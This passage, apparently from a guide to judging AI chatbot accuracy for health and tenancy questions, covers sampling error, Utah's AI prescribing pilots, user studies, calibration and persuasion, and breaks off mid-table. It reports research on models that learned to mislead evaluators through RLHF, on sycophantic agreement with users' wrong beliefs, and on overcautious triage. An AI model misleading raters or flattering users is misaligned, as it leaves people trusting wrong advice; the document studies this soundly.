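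The general rule comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Checks without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

These are upper limits, and the true error rate may be much lower. One error in 100 checks raises the limit to 4.7%, and five errors raise it to about 10%.

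The rule works only if the checked answers are a random sample of the answers people will rely on, and if they are separate cases. The 128 correct replies about textbook emergencies would seem to put the error rate below 2.3%. But they concern four patients, whom the researchers described over and over with small changes. Four separate clean checks leave room for an error rate of 53%. (With so few checks 3/*n* is too rough, and this figure comes from the exact formula.)

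An experiment that Utah began in October 2026 shows both the value and the limits of such counting. The state allows a company called Nolla Health to have an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. The pilot covers only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and patients with severe or complex cases go to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

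State authorisation is not itself evidence of accuracy. Utah relaxes certain rules for Nolla for twelve months under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), but expressly declines to endorse or approve its use of AI. Evidence of accuracy is supposed to come from reviews during the pilot. Under Nolla's plan, described in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently review every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The AI then prescribes directly, and a physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly, until the pilot reaches 500 patients. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates.

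If the physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and if they found none in 500 cases, it could be as high as 0.6%. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval. It could disagree with physicians in five of the first 100 cases and still meet the agreement target. If all five were errors, the true error rate could be about 10%.

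The requirement of no serious adverse events is stricter, but 500 patients are too few to reliably reveal rare harm. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 would be seriously harmed. This matters less for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, than it would for heart drugs under the same plan.

The monthly sample, by contrast, is meant to catch a system that gets worse. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and a faulty update makes 10 of them wrong. A random tenth of the prescriptions would include at least one of the 10 about two times in three. In the remaining months, the reviewers would find no errors, and the fault would be discovered only if it caused a side effect or an escalation.

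Agreement with a physician also doesn't guarantee that the AI is right, since physicians disagree with one another. The reviewers may have only the same photographs and questionnaire as the AI, so they can miss whatever those leave out. If they see its prescription before forming their own view, automation bias may lead them to approve it too readily.

Utah's earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, gives an idea of how large these effects can be. Before the pilot started, the company's data showed its AI matching doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In the pilot's first months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals, and the figure rose to 97% after a second physician's review, as ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports. The 99%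 and the 91% may not measure quite the same thing, but I would put more weight on the figure from the pilot, where physicians reviewed what the AI did with real requests. The rise to 97% suggests that many of the first objections were points on which doctors reasonably disagree.

The renewal pilot also has larger samples. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes a plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients as they go and the next 1,000 afterwards. If none of those 1,250 patients were seriously harmed, the rate of serious harm would probably be below 0.24%. For the patient, though, the 91% figure may be at least as informative, because it covers the ordinary mistakes that are common enough to count.

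### Your own record

Ben can also track how the chatbot's answers to his own questions turn out. He can write down its answer and his own before he knows the outcome, then add the right answer when a tribunal, a deposit scheme or a lawyer supplies it. If he relies on memory instead, he will probably remember a spectacular mistake better than a dozen routine successes.

Suppose that after a few years Ben has 20 such yes/no questions, of which the chatbot got 17 right and he got 10 right. A score of 17 out of 20 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 62% to 97%, which is too wide a range to be much use. He learns more by comparing its answers with his own. Suppose they disagreed on 9 questions, and the chatbot was right on 8 of them. If they were equally good, a split that favourable to the chatbot would occur only about 2% of the time. Ben can therefore be fairly sure that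 the chatbot is more accurate than he is, even though he knows its accuracy only roughly.

A tenant's record of the chatbot's accuracy covers only questions where he later learned the right answer, and those may be unusual. A dispute over a deposit ends in a ruling that he can compare with the chatbot's advice. But if the chatbot wrongly tells him that he must pay for a repair, he may just pay and never discover the error. If a landlord gives in after an impressive letter, that doesn't prove the chatbot right either, because the landlord may only have wanted to avoid an argument.

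People who don't know how accurate an AI is on their kind of question often judge it by its answers to other kinds. An accountant who sees a chatbot answer tax questions well might then trust it about a rash. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of such inferences across 79 kinds of task. They showed people how a model had done on one question and asked how they expected it to do on another. People generalised in predictable ways, but the models' results did not follow the same pattern. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people who had seen them answer other questions well used them where they were weak.

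Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI Performance* that people assume what is hard for humans is hard for AI. Similar reasoning works for human advisers, since someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add fractions. But when people in their experiments applied it to AI, they became too pessimistic after it failed a task that humans find easy, and too optimistic after it passed one that humans find hard. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gives parenting advice, unhelpful answers damaged users' trust more when they were further from what a person might have said, even though they were no less helpful.

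A cautious layperson might test ChatGPT Health on emergencies that everybody recognises, such as a drooping face and a weak arm, and see it answer correctly every time. Those tests would give no warning about the asthma patient in the ChatGPT Health results, whose danger lay in a gradual decline that is much harder for a layperson to judge. The questions that non-experts can mark tend to be well known, and a model has probably seen many examples of them.

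Models that do better on one broad test usually do better on others, so if one chatbot has a better record than another on tax questions, that is some reason to prefer it for medical questions too. It is a much weaker reason to think that its medical answers are as accurate as its tax answers.

### From an old model to a current one

AI models are often out of date by the time a careful test of them is published. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran their test over three days in January 2026, on a service that, according to their log, used a version of GPT-5 mini. The companies that made that model and the models in the re-run have all released newer ones since.

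Fraile Navarro and colleagues expect their percentages to change over time but the effects of format to last. It seems sensible to read old tests in general this way, more as a guide to where errors are likely than as a measure of the current error rate. In the re-run, every model did worse in free text when it had only symptoms and history. The average was 85% with test results and 73% without them. A person using a newer model still has good reason to suspect that it will do worse when it has less information.

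Specific failures carry over less reliably from one AI to another. ChatGPT Health sometimes underestimated the urgency of the ketoacidosis case, but with the original wording and instructions, the six other models recommended the emergency department every time. Most of them still underestimated the urgency of the asthma case when it came without test results. Nobody could have predicted from the first test alone which of the two problems would also appear in other models.

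A stronger model also may not be better at everything the old one did. In a small extra test, again by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.7% without extended reasoning and 81.7% with it, mainly because the extra reasoning made it overcautious about patients without test results. This was a single run and the difference may be chance, but it illustrates how a general improvement can come with a loss on one kind of question.

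An organisation that has paid for an audit can update it cheaply. Suppose the charity's lawyer found 92 of the 100 answers right. When a new model comes out, a volunteer asks it the same 100 questions and notes which recommendations have changed. If 12 have changed, the lawyer needs to check only those, which costs £360 instead of £3,000. Suppose 6 of them correct old errors, 4 are new errors, and 2 are still wrong but in a different way. The score has risen from 92 to 94. But if all 4 new errors concern deposits, tenants with deposit questions may be worse off, and the charity should have more deposit answers checked before it recommends the new model to those tenants.

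The old questions become less useful over time. The law may change, which makes the old marks wrong, and a later model may be trained on questions the charity has published, so that it scores well on them without being any better on new ones. The charity should therefore replace some of the old questions each time with ones tenants have asked recently.

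## Giving the AI the facts it needs

Anna needs to know how accurate the chatbot is when she describes the headache herself. Suppose it gives the right advice 95% of the time when people mention that the pain came on suddenly, and 55% of the time when they don't. If three quarters of people mention it, the chatbot is right for 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 55% = 85% of them, the figure used for Anna so far. But that average combines two very different groups. Assuming the nurse and a web search are each equally accurate for both groups, someone who mentions the sudden start should follow the chatbot (95%) over the nurse (90%), while someone who leaves it out would do better with a web search (70%) than with the chatbot (55%).

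People who leave out the detail usually don't know that it matters unless someone asks for it, as a nurse would, so they can't tell that they should search instead.

### An experiment with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy is lost between a model and its users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illness at home and revised them until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each scenario.

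Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults each imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. For each scenario, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

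When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group did no differently on the course of action, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

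The fall from 94.9% to about a third probably overstates the loss. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to be right, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Comparing their choices of a course of action is fairer, because people and models both had to pick one of five options, and this is also the choice Anna has to make. The loss there was smaller, at 12 points or more, but still enough to cancel any advantage over a web search.

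People playing patients differ from real patients in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The participants had read a description that contained every fact they needed, which someone with a real headache doesn't have. But a real patient can answer a question about the pain by paying attention to it, and has a stronger reason to try.

### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues also checked how often a relevant condition came up at any point in the conversation.

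| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | User's final answer included one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

On average, 95 people in 100 would have heard of a relevant condition if the model had seen the whole scenario. In the actual conversations, 69 heard of one, and at most about 34 wrote one down. The model that did worst alone did best in conversation, although the differences in the middle column could be due to chance.

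Part of the drop from 95 to 69 came from users leaving out information. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario, and found that 16 of the opening messages lacked information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of those 16 conversations, the user mentioned more symptoms later. With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete openings could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. One participant with the gallstones scenario reported stomach pain but didn't say where it was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

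The models also made mistakes. Two of them gave too much weight to a single term in the user's message that had little to do with the illness, in one case "Saudi Arabia". Others gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. Some users narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

The drop from 69 to 34 happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were correct. So people did little better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions, as one would expect of non-experts who see a right answer beside two wrong ones.

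Ben has the same difficulty with his carpet. In a study in *LexPilot* (2026), 8 law students and 8 students from other subjects each read the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the person suing. Their messages were of similar length, but the law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered key to the dispute, while the others included 68.1%. The law students may have remembered legal facts better, and 16 people is a very small sample. Ben would forget less because he lived through the events, but he would still have to guess which of them a lawyer would want to know about.

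### Two messages about one headache

One of the ten scenarios is close to Anna's. A student at the cinema suddenly gets a severe headache from a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, The Star's reprint of a *New York Times* article, gives the messages two participants sent to GPT-4o about it.

One person described "a terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down, and light that hurt their eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended fluids, painkillers and rest in a dark, quiet room. The other wrote, "I have suddenly developed the worst headache ever", also mentioned a stiff neck and trouble with light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room or call emergency services, because the symptoms could mean meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

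The model had a good reason to treat the second message as more urgent, because a sudden start is one of the main signs that separate a bleed from a migraine. Its reply to the first message was still bad. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be meningitis however it began, and the model could have asked how quickly the pain came on. Bean and colleagues present the two replies as inconsistent answers to similar messages. Some of the contrast may be chance, since each message got only one reply and a chatbot can answer the same words differently on another try.

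### Whether newer models have closed the gap

All three models are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the company had retired the model in the study, and that current ones are significantly better at health questions and roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but doubt that users will necessarily benefit. A model that improves only when it has the full facts would widen the gap.

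As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published controlled trial comparing lay users given 2026's leading models with people using other sources, so nobody can say whether the gap has narrowed. The company's figures describe the models' behaviour and don't count how many users end up in the right place.

The closest evidence comes from a Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which put five versions of a chatbot into the Fitbit app. 13,917 people each discussed their own symptoms with a version chosen at random. One version let the user lead the conversation, much as an ordinary chatbot does, and the other four asked follow-up questions. The study counted a chatbot as accurate if its five likeliest diagnoses included the one the participant reported from a doctor or other professional. The four versions that asked questions were on average 27.6% more accurate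 than the one that did not.

This large experiment with real symptoms supports the idea that missing facts were reducing accuracy. It doesn't settle the dispute about newer models, since the chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is old. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and people who have seen a doctor may have clearer or more serious illnesses than those who haven't. The experiment also had no group without AI. The score depends on the chatbot's list, so it leaves out the stage at which Bean's participants lost half of the relevant conditions they had heard of.

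Two smaller pieces of evidence are encouraging but limited. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) describes a clinic study in which the supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation on the preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. By the rule of three, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%, and the study had no comparison group. Xi (2026), in *2 Minute Medicine*, summarises work by Cotte and colleagues in which people became less uncertain and sought more appropriate care after using an AI symptom checker. That study rightly measured what people did, but a purpose-built symptom checker may guide its users better than a general chatbot.

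### Chatbots that ask first

Doctors usually ask for the important facts instead of waiting for the patient to volunteer them. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* found that physicians' first replies to written health questions were often a series of questions, while chatbots usually gave a ranked list of explanations with an occasional question.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *preformulation gap* for the distance between a vague or misleading complaint and a description that a clinician could use. In its example, a person writes that they are throwing up and that it may be food poisoning. In July 2026 ChatGPT replied with a long message about fluids and bland food, and asked about other medical conditions only near the end. If the person has diabetes and has skipped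 an insulin injection, the vomiting could be a sign of ketoacidosis, but someone that ill might stop reading before they reach the question about other conditions.

The researchers tested three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on four invented patients whose first message made the problem sound minor or said little about it. In 9 of 12 first replies, the models gave advice on managing the problem at home before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers told the models to ask first for the few facts most likely to change the urgency, such as age, location, severity, timing and danger signs, the number fell to 0 of 12. The instruction was least necessary when the first message sounded alarming, as all three models asked questions straight away when the complaint was chest pain.

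With the instruction, the models asked more questions, but not always the right one. Only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply, and none did without the instruction. The study has four cases and no real patients, so it can show that an instruction changes what models do, but not how many people it would help. Anna could type something similar herself, but it might work less well because the study's instruction was part of the chatbot's setup.

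People also have to answer the AI's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues watched people discuss their own health with several versions of a Google chatbot. When one version asked questions for at least four turns before answering, all 10 participants responded to them, and 8 preferred it to a version that answered immediately. When another put its questions inside long replies, only 1 participant in 10 answered them directly, and one thought they were rhetorical. In a later comparison with 130 people, participants rated a chatbot that asked clarifying questions as more helpful and better tailored to them than an ordinary one, but were neutral about which they would use next time. These ratings measure satisfaction, and Sayres and colleagues cite other work in which prompting models to ask clarifying questions made them perform worse.

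Answering an assistant's questions can also make users more likely to accept wrong advice. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or a flat. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person received three replies, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling an installation after the deadline. People who had answered questions were more satisfied, spent less time on the replies, and accepted more of them unchanged, including the wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision they had been asked about.

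Because the researchers planted the errors, the experiment measures how much less people check a reply after answering questions, but not any gain in accuracy from the questions. A rough calculation suggests that the gain matters more for a non-expert. Suppose questions raise the share of right answers from 75% to 85%. A user who answers no questions, but spots and corrects a quarter of the wrong answers, ends up right 81% of the time. A user who answers the questions and then checks nothing is right 85% of the time. Users may catch fewer than a quarter of factual errors. In a pilot with 21 people, 6 noticed a broken requirement, but only 1 noticed a reply that contradicted its own source. Anna should still check a reply against what she told the chatbot, since she doesn't need medical knowledge to see if it has recommended a drug she said she is allergic to.

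### Putting the whole case in one message

The timing of the facts may also matter. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to rate the urgency of emergency patients on a five-level scale. The models saw either a complete hospital record or a conversation between a nurse and a patient, which the researchers revealed in stages. The researchers scored agreement with the correct ratings on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and large errors lowered the score more than small ones.

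Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.59 when given the complete record. Every model did worse with the conversations, and seeing more of the conversation hardly helped. Removing the opening exchange, where the patient states the main complaint, changed the ratings at every later stage, while removing parts of the middle made almost no difference. The models could pick out the warning signs in the later turns when asked, but did not use them well in their ratings. On 50 of the conversations, where each rater could choose when to decide, the best model scored 0.295 and all three emergency clinicians scored above 0.88.

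The comparison is imperfect because hospital records are tidier than conversations as well as more complete, and because AI had written most of the conversations. But at the last stage the models had the whole conversation, so a shortage of facts cannot be the full explanation.

This seems to conflict with the Fitbit experiment, in which follow-up questions helped, but the tasks differed, since one concerned the likely diagnosis and the other the urgency. If it is not an emergency, a user can apply both findings by letting the chatbot ask its questions, then sending all the answers in a single message in a new conversation. Nobody has tested this routine on lay users, but it takes only a couple of minutes.

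A non-expert can write such a message without deciding which facts are relevant. Bean's scenarios deliberately included details about lifestyle and history that were irrelevant to the illness, and the models still named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario. Leaving out a relevant fact is therefore probably riskier than including several irrelevant ones.

For the same reason, it makes sense to paste in test results, a list of medicines or the exact wording of a contract. In the comparison described earlier, models did better on cases that included test results, but researchers had supplied those results. A patient may copy the wrong page or an outdated one. The evidence on photographs is mixed. Sayres and colleagues cite studies in which AI tools that analyse smartphone pictures helped people name skin conditions more accurately, but users tended to fixate on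 the example images they were shown. Use of a skin cancer detection app was followed by more insurance claims for malignant growths, which could mean that the app found cancers earlier or that it found some that would never have caused harm.

Other people's reassurance is better left out, or at least labelled as opinion. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the odds of a changed recommendation in borderline cases were 11.7 times as high when the AI was told that friends or family thought the symptoms were minor. Most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

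### A vague question rewritten

Anna's first attempt might be "Terrible headache tonight, could it be stress?" It gives one symptom and proposes a harmless cause. A usable version would be:

> I'm 34 and at home alone. At ten this evening I got the worst headache of my life, and it reached full strength in under a minute. It's all over my head and hasn't eased. My neck also feels stiff. I haven't hit my head, I don't normally get headaches, and I have no long-term illnesses. The only medicine I take is the contraceptive pill. I was going to take ibuprofen and go to bed. How soon do I need care, and where? If this could be an emergency, say so first. Otherwise, before you answer, ask me for anything that would change your advice.

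Anna could write this without knowing anything about bleeds. She says who she is, what she feels and where, how bad it is, when and how fast it started, how it has changed, what else is different, and what she takes. She also states her plan so the chatbot can object to it. In tests by Hua and colleagues, models corrected a dangerous plan in 8 of 9 cases even without special instructions. She asks for any emergency warning first because she shouldn't spend ten minutes answering questions when she might have a bleed.

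When asking about his carpet, Ben would tell the AI where he lives, the dates of the tenancy, the age and condition of the carpet when he moved in, the landlord's exact words, and anything he has already signed or paid. If he doesn't know which clause of the tenancy agreement matters, he can paste in the whole agreement with the names removed.

The housing charity could save its tenants the trouble by putting those questions in a form that they fill in before the chatbot answers. The form doesn't need to be tailored to each tenant. One of the Fitbit versions asked everybody the same list of questions, whatever they had said, and it was also more accurate than the version that let the user lead the conversation.

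## Reading confidence and agreement as clues

Anna has described her headache in full, and the chatbot has told her to go to hospital. Even if it is usually right about messages like hers, she wants to know whether it is right this time. She can't judge the medical advice herself, but she can see how sure the chatbot sounds, ask it again, or ask another chatbot the same question.

As with Goldman's advisers, such a clue helps only if it appears in a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. Suppose the chatbot is right 85% of the time, and says "I'm confident" in 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones (invented figures). Out of 1,000 answers, the phrase would appear in 510 right ones and 45 wrong ones. An answer with the phrase would therefore have a 92% chance of being right, and an answer without it a 76% chance.

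### Stated confidence

To measure calibration, researchers ask a model many questions with known answers, have it state how sure it is each time, and group the answers by the confidence it gave. An invented chatbot might produce these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 20 | 11 (55%) | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 points |

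The model's average confidence is 83.5%, but only 72% of its answers are right, so it is overconfident by 11.5 points. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, which is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, weighted by the number of answers in each group. It is also 11.5 points here because the model is overconfident in every group. A model that was overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others could have no overconfidence on average and still have a large calibration error.

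This chatbot's answers are right 80% of the time when labelled "95%" and 55% of the time when labelled "60%". Ben would be wrong to take the "95%" literally, but the labels still help him tell which answers are more likely to be right.

Real models show a similar pattern. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, the newest from 2025. On average, they were 88% sure of their answers and right 79% of the time. The overconfidence came from hard questions. When the models had to predict a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34%, but the true chance of being right was about 10%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, nearly all of them were underconfident. People show the same tendency, and one explanation is that confidence is only a rough guide to accuracy. If a model can't tell very well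 which questions are hard, its confidence will fall too little on the hard ones and rise too little on the easy ones.

The same stated confidence can therefore come with different levels of accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave GPT-5.6-sol a simple chart-reading quiz, on which it was 98% sure on average and right 97% of the time. On harder questions about a set of financial documents, it was still about 98% sure but right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated confidence close to its actual accuracy on the documents. The exact figures deserve some caution because there were only 41 document questions and Sánchez works for a company that builds such audits, but the pattern fits the larger study.

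Calibration also differs a lot between models of the same period. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) graded 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, on which lower is better. Someone who guessed among the four options and reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. Correct answers also improve the Brier score, so it is not a pure measure of calibration. Within each generation, the larger model scored better than the smaller one. That matters to Anna because consumer services sometimes run on small models, as ChatGPT Health did in January.

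On some tasks, some models' highest confidence ratings are reliable. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 12 to 13 points for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2 was off by less than 1 point, Claude by 5 and Gemini by 12. But GPT-5.2 was off by 50 points at one of the lower levels. These figures are for proofs and may not apply to other kinds of questions, such as medical ones.

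A chatbot that is right 75% of the time and says "75%" after every answer is perfectly calibrated, but Ben can't use its confidence to pick out the wrong answers. A separate measure, the *AUC*, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The invented chatbot in the table has an AUC of 0.62.

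*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which the confidence signal is well calibrated but sorts right answers from wrong ones imperfectly. To cut the error rate from 25% to 5% by keeping only the most confident answers, a user has to throw away more than half of the right ones. If Ben asked 100 questions, he would keep at most 37 right answers and about 2 wrong ones, and would need another way to settle the remaining 60 or so. That could still suit him if he has a cheap alternative, such as an advice line.

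### What people read into the wording

Most users never see a chatbot's confidence score, and judge how sure it is from the way it writes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information users lose this way. The researchers first calculated the models' internal confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. Then they showed people the questions with the models' answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

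The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. The test probably exaggerates that overestimate, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and anyone used to a chatbot that is usually right would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

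In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in three lengths. People were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence that gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence.

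Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's confidence in the answers was closer to how often the answers were right, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So wording that matches the model's confidence can help people who know nothing about the subject. But the models are old, and the researchers selected the matching cases afterward, so nobody had used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence.

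The better judgements did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, people had to give their own answer after reading the model's, and their accuracy did not improve when the wording matched. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had nothing better to replace it with. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Anna is in a better position if she can respond to "I'm not sure" by calling a nurse.

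### Fluent and persuasive answers

A fluent answer that addresses the question seems more trustworthy than a rambling one. In Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models answered 737 legal questions. An automatic score measured how well each answer addressed its question, and another measured how well it agreed with an expert's answer. The correlation between the two was 0.08, close to none. One reason is that almost all the answers were on topic, so the first score varied little. For the same reason, a reader can't tell right answers from wrong ones by whether they address the question.

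In this test, longer answers tended to agree more with the experts' answers, partly because a long answer gives the marker more to give credit for. Length is therefore no reason for suspicion, but people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues gave it more weight than it deserved.

The kind of fact an answer depends on is a more useful clue. Of the ten written questions that were hardest for the models in the Colombian test, seven asked for an exact detail, either the judge responsible for a ruling or the article of a recent law that governed some matter. The models had no internet access, and such questions would be easier for a chatbot that can search. Still, Ben can see without knowing any law that his whole case depends on one article number, and that this is the part to look up.

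The way developers train chatbots can make wrong answers more convincing. Developers commonly reward the answers that human raters like, and raters can't penalise errors they miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues reported that models trained to win approval learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answers were wrong.

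For comparison, the researchers trained a model with a reward it could earn only by being right. Its answers became more accurate, but people's approval of them rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, its explanations were generally unconvincing, and people often marked themselves unsure about correct answers. Because the answers were less convincing than their accuracy warranted, people in that experiment relied on them too little.

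AI has since become more persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at changing minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Ben should therefore expect to feel convinced whether a chatbot's answer is right or wrong, though the finding doesn't imply that chatbots usually argue for false conclusions. He can test this by opening a new conversation and asking for the strongest case that he must pay for the carpet. If that also convinces him, then feeling convinced the first time was not evidence that the answer was right.

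### Agreement with the user

Models tend towards *sycophancy*, agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe, so Ben may also feel reassured when the chatbot confirms a mistaken belief. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment on seven families of models, in which users said what they believed the answer to be. When the belief was wrong, the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across families. In other studies the paper reviews, people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased, so users can't rely on noticing sycophancy.

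A model sometimes agrees with a user's wrong opinion even when it can answer the question correctly. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used only questions that its three models answered correctly when the user gave no opinion. A user's wrong opinion still changed some of their answers, and it did so more often when the user kept repeating it over several rounds. So if Ben argues with a chatbot until it agrees with him, its agreement is very weak evidence that he was right.

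Suppose, as before, that Ben is right on 60% of yes/no questions, the chatbot is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. If he asks a neutral question and the chatbot gives the answer he had in mind, that answer is right 86% of the time. Suppose instead that he states his opinion first, and the chatbot agrees with 95% of his right opinions and 60% of his wrong ones (again, invented figures). When it agrees, he is now right only 70% of the time. The chatbot's accuracy also falls, from 80% to 73%.

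Disagreement, however, becomes more informative when Ben has told the chatbot what he thinks. If it then contradicts him, it is right 84% of the time, up from 73% after a neutral question, because it rarely contradicts a correct opinion.

The simplest precaution is to leave the opinion out of the prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests that models may respond to any claim in the prompt, whoever makes it, so attributing the opinion to someone else may not work. Consistent with this, ChatGPT Health tended to rate symptoms as less urgent when friends had played them down. Anna can still mention her plan to take ibuprofen and go to bed, as long as she presents it as a plan and not a diagnosis.

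### Asking the same model again

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer on another try. If Anna asks ten times and gets "go to hospital" seven times and "stay at home" three times, at least three of the answers are wrong, and the model doesn't strongly favor either one. Getting the same answer all ten times is only limited evidence that it is right, because a model that has learned something false will repeat it.

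*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well agreement between a model's repeated attempts predicts a correct answer on difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table compares how often a model's most common answer was right across all questions with how often it was right on those where at least 80% of its attempts agreed.

| Model | Right on all questions | Right when at least 80% of attempts agreed |
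| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% |
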